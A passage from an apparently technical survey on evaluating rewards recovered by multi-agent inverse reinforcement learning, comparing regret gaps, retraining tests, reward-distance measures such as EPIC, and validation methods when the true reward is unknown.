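- The regret gap is Regret(σ) − Regret(σ_E), where regret is the most that any agent could gain by ignoring or reinterpreting its recommendations.

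With one agent, matching the expert's value is equivalent to matching its regret. For several agents, Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learned mediator visits each state and recommends each joint action exactly as often as the expert does, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. The gap comes from states that are reached only when someone disobeys. If one driver using a routing app leaves the recommended route, the app has to direct the others in a situation that no recording covers, and bad advice there can make leaving worthwhile. More recordings of obedient drivers would not help. Tang and colleagues' algorithms require either demonstrations that cover every state or an expert who can answer questions.

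A small regret gap does not guarantee a small value gap either. If the expert recommends (Go, Go) and the learner recommends (Wait, Wait), the regret gap is zero and the value gap is 7.2. Tang and colleagues prove that a regret gap of zero ensures equal values if it holds for every possible reward and deviation, but experimenters usually check only the true reward. Reporting both measures is therefore sensible.

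### Retraining under changed conditions

The most direct test of whether a learned reward transfers is to change the transitions or the partners, train a new policy on that reward, and score the policy with the true reward. This score should be compared with at least the scores of a policy trained on the true reward under the same new conditions and of the old policy used without retraining. Fu, Luo and Levine ran this kind of test for AIRL by moving a wall, and Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues did so for bidders by weakening their rivals.

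When a new policy is trained on a recovered reward, its score depends on the training as well as the reward. In the original AIRL experiments, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward after the maze wall moved. Gleave and colleagues used a similar pair of mazes and got −22.7 for the state-only reward, against −6.6 for the true one. A poor score can mean that the reward is wrong or that the new policy failed to optimise it, and a measure of distance between reward functions, such as EPIC, can help distinguish the two.

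The change must also expose the error. Suppose the first hunter maximises the alternative reward of 3, 0, 1.3 and −10. It hunts stag with a partner who always hunts stag, and receives the full true reward of 3. If the partner always hunts hare instead, the first hunter still hunts stag to avoid the supposed −10, and receives a true reward of 0 when hunting hare would have given it 1. An experimenter who tested only the first partner would conclude that the alternative reward was fine.

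Retraining all the agents in a game together can give misleading results, because players with the right reward may still settle on (Wait, Wait) and players with a wrong one may reach (Go, Go). Repeating the training from many starting points, with both the learned and the true reward, shows how often this happens. Another option is to retrain one agent at a time against fixed partners, which makes that agent's best possible return well defined.

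In their Overcooked test, Villin and Dimitrakakis let the partner adapt and also scored how well the partner did. The partner's score was important because an agent that misjudges what its partner wants may still do almost as well itself.

### What each test detects

The table compares the tests on shaping, on zero-average terms, and on whether they notice that the agents have settled on a worse equilibrium.

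| Test | Shaping | Zero-average terms | Worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the original game | No | Only if play changes | Yes |
| Step-by-step correlation | Yes, even if harmless | Yes, if the sample includes rare joint actions | No |
| Correlation of trajectory totals | Only through start and end states | Yes, if the sample includes rare joint actions | No |
| EPIC with joint actions | Only the harmful kind | Yes, with a broad sample | No |
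| DARD or STARC with joint actions | Only the harmful kind, using the new transitions | Yes, with a broad sample | No |
| Nash imitation gap and regret gap | No | Only if play changes | No |
| Retraining with new transitions | Yes, if the change exposes it | Only if the partners' play changes | Yes |
| Retraining with new partners | Only if they change which states follow | Yes, if they differ enough | Yes, if all agents retrain |

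None of these tests reliably detects an error in scale. Squared error does, but it also counts harmless shaping.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Nearly all of these tests need the ground-truth reward, which nobody has for people or animals. The substitute is to predict their behaviour under changed conditions, such as a new road layout or a new partner. Predicting new recordings from the same situation tests only the policy, because every reward in the feasible set leads to the same prediction for the observed equilibrium. Prediction under changed conditions is the retraining test with people's actual choices in place of the true reward, and it is the strongest evidence available from human data. A prediction may still fail for reasons other than a wrong reward, for instance because people need time to adjust.

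The analyst can also estimate people's policies from the data and compute their equilibrium gap under the learned rewards, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do when they infer rewards. A large gap shows that the rewards do not explain the behaviour, but a small gap shows only that they are compatible with it. For example, a reward of zero everywhere gives a Nash gap of zero whatever people do. The QRE gaps are zero for that reward only if people choose at random.

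Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reward to a large, expensive set of human judgements and using it as a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward in EPIC distance, then a learned reward within 0.10 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. But the 0.05 is hard to establish without knowing the true reward. They also suggest grouping the rewards that different methods recover, reasoning that a result several methods share is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share assumptions. For example, two methods that both favour small rewards may agree because of that preference.

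In the mouse experiment, *MA-UITD* relied on a restricted form of reward and on consistency across animals. The followers' inferred rewards rose near their partners in all five pairs, so one unusual pair is unlikely to explain the pattern. But consistency cannot show whether followers value closeness itself or only the food, because either would produce the same pattern in every pair. Moving the food so that a follower could reach it without its partner would help distinguish these explanations.
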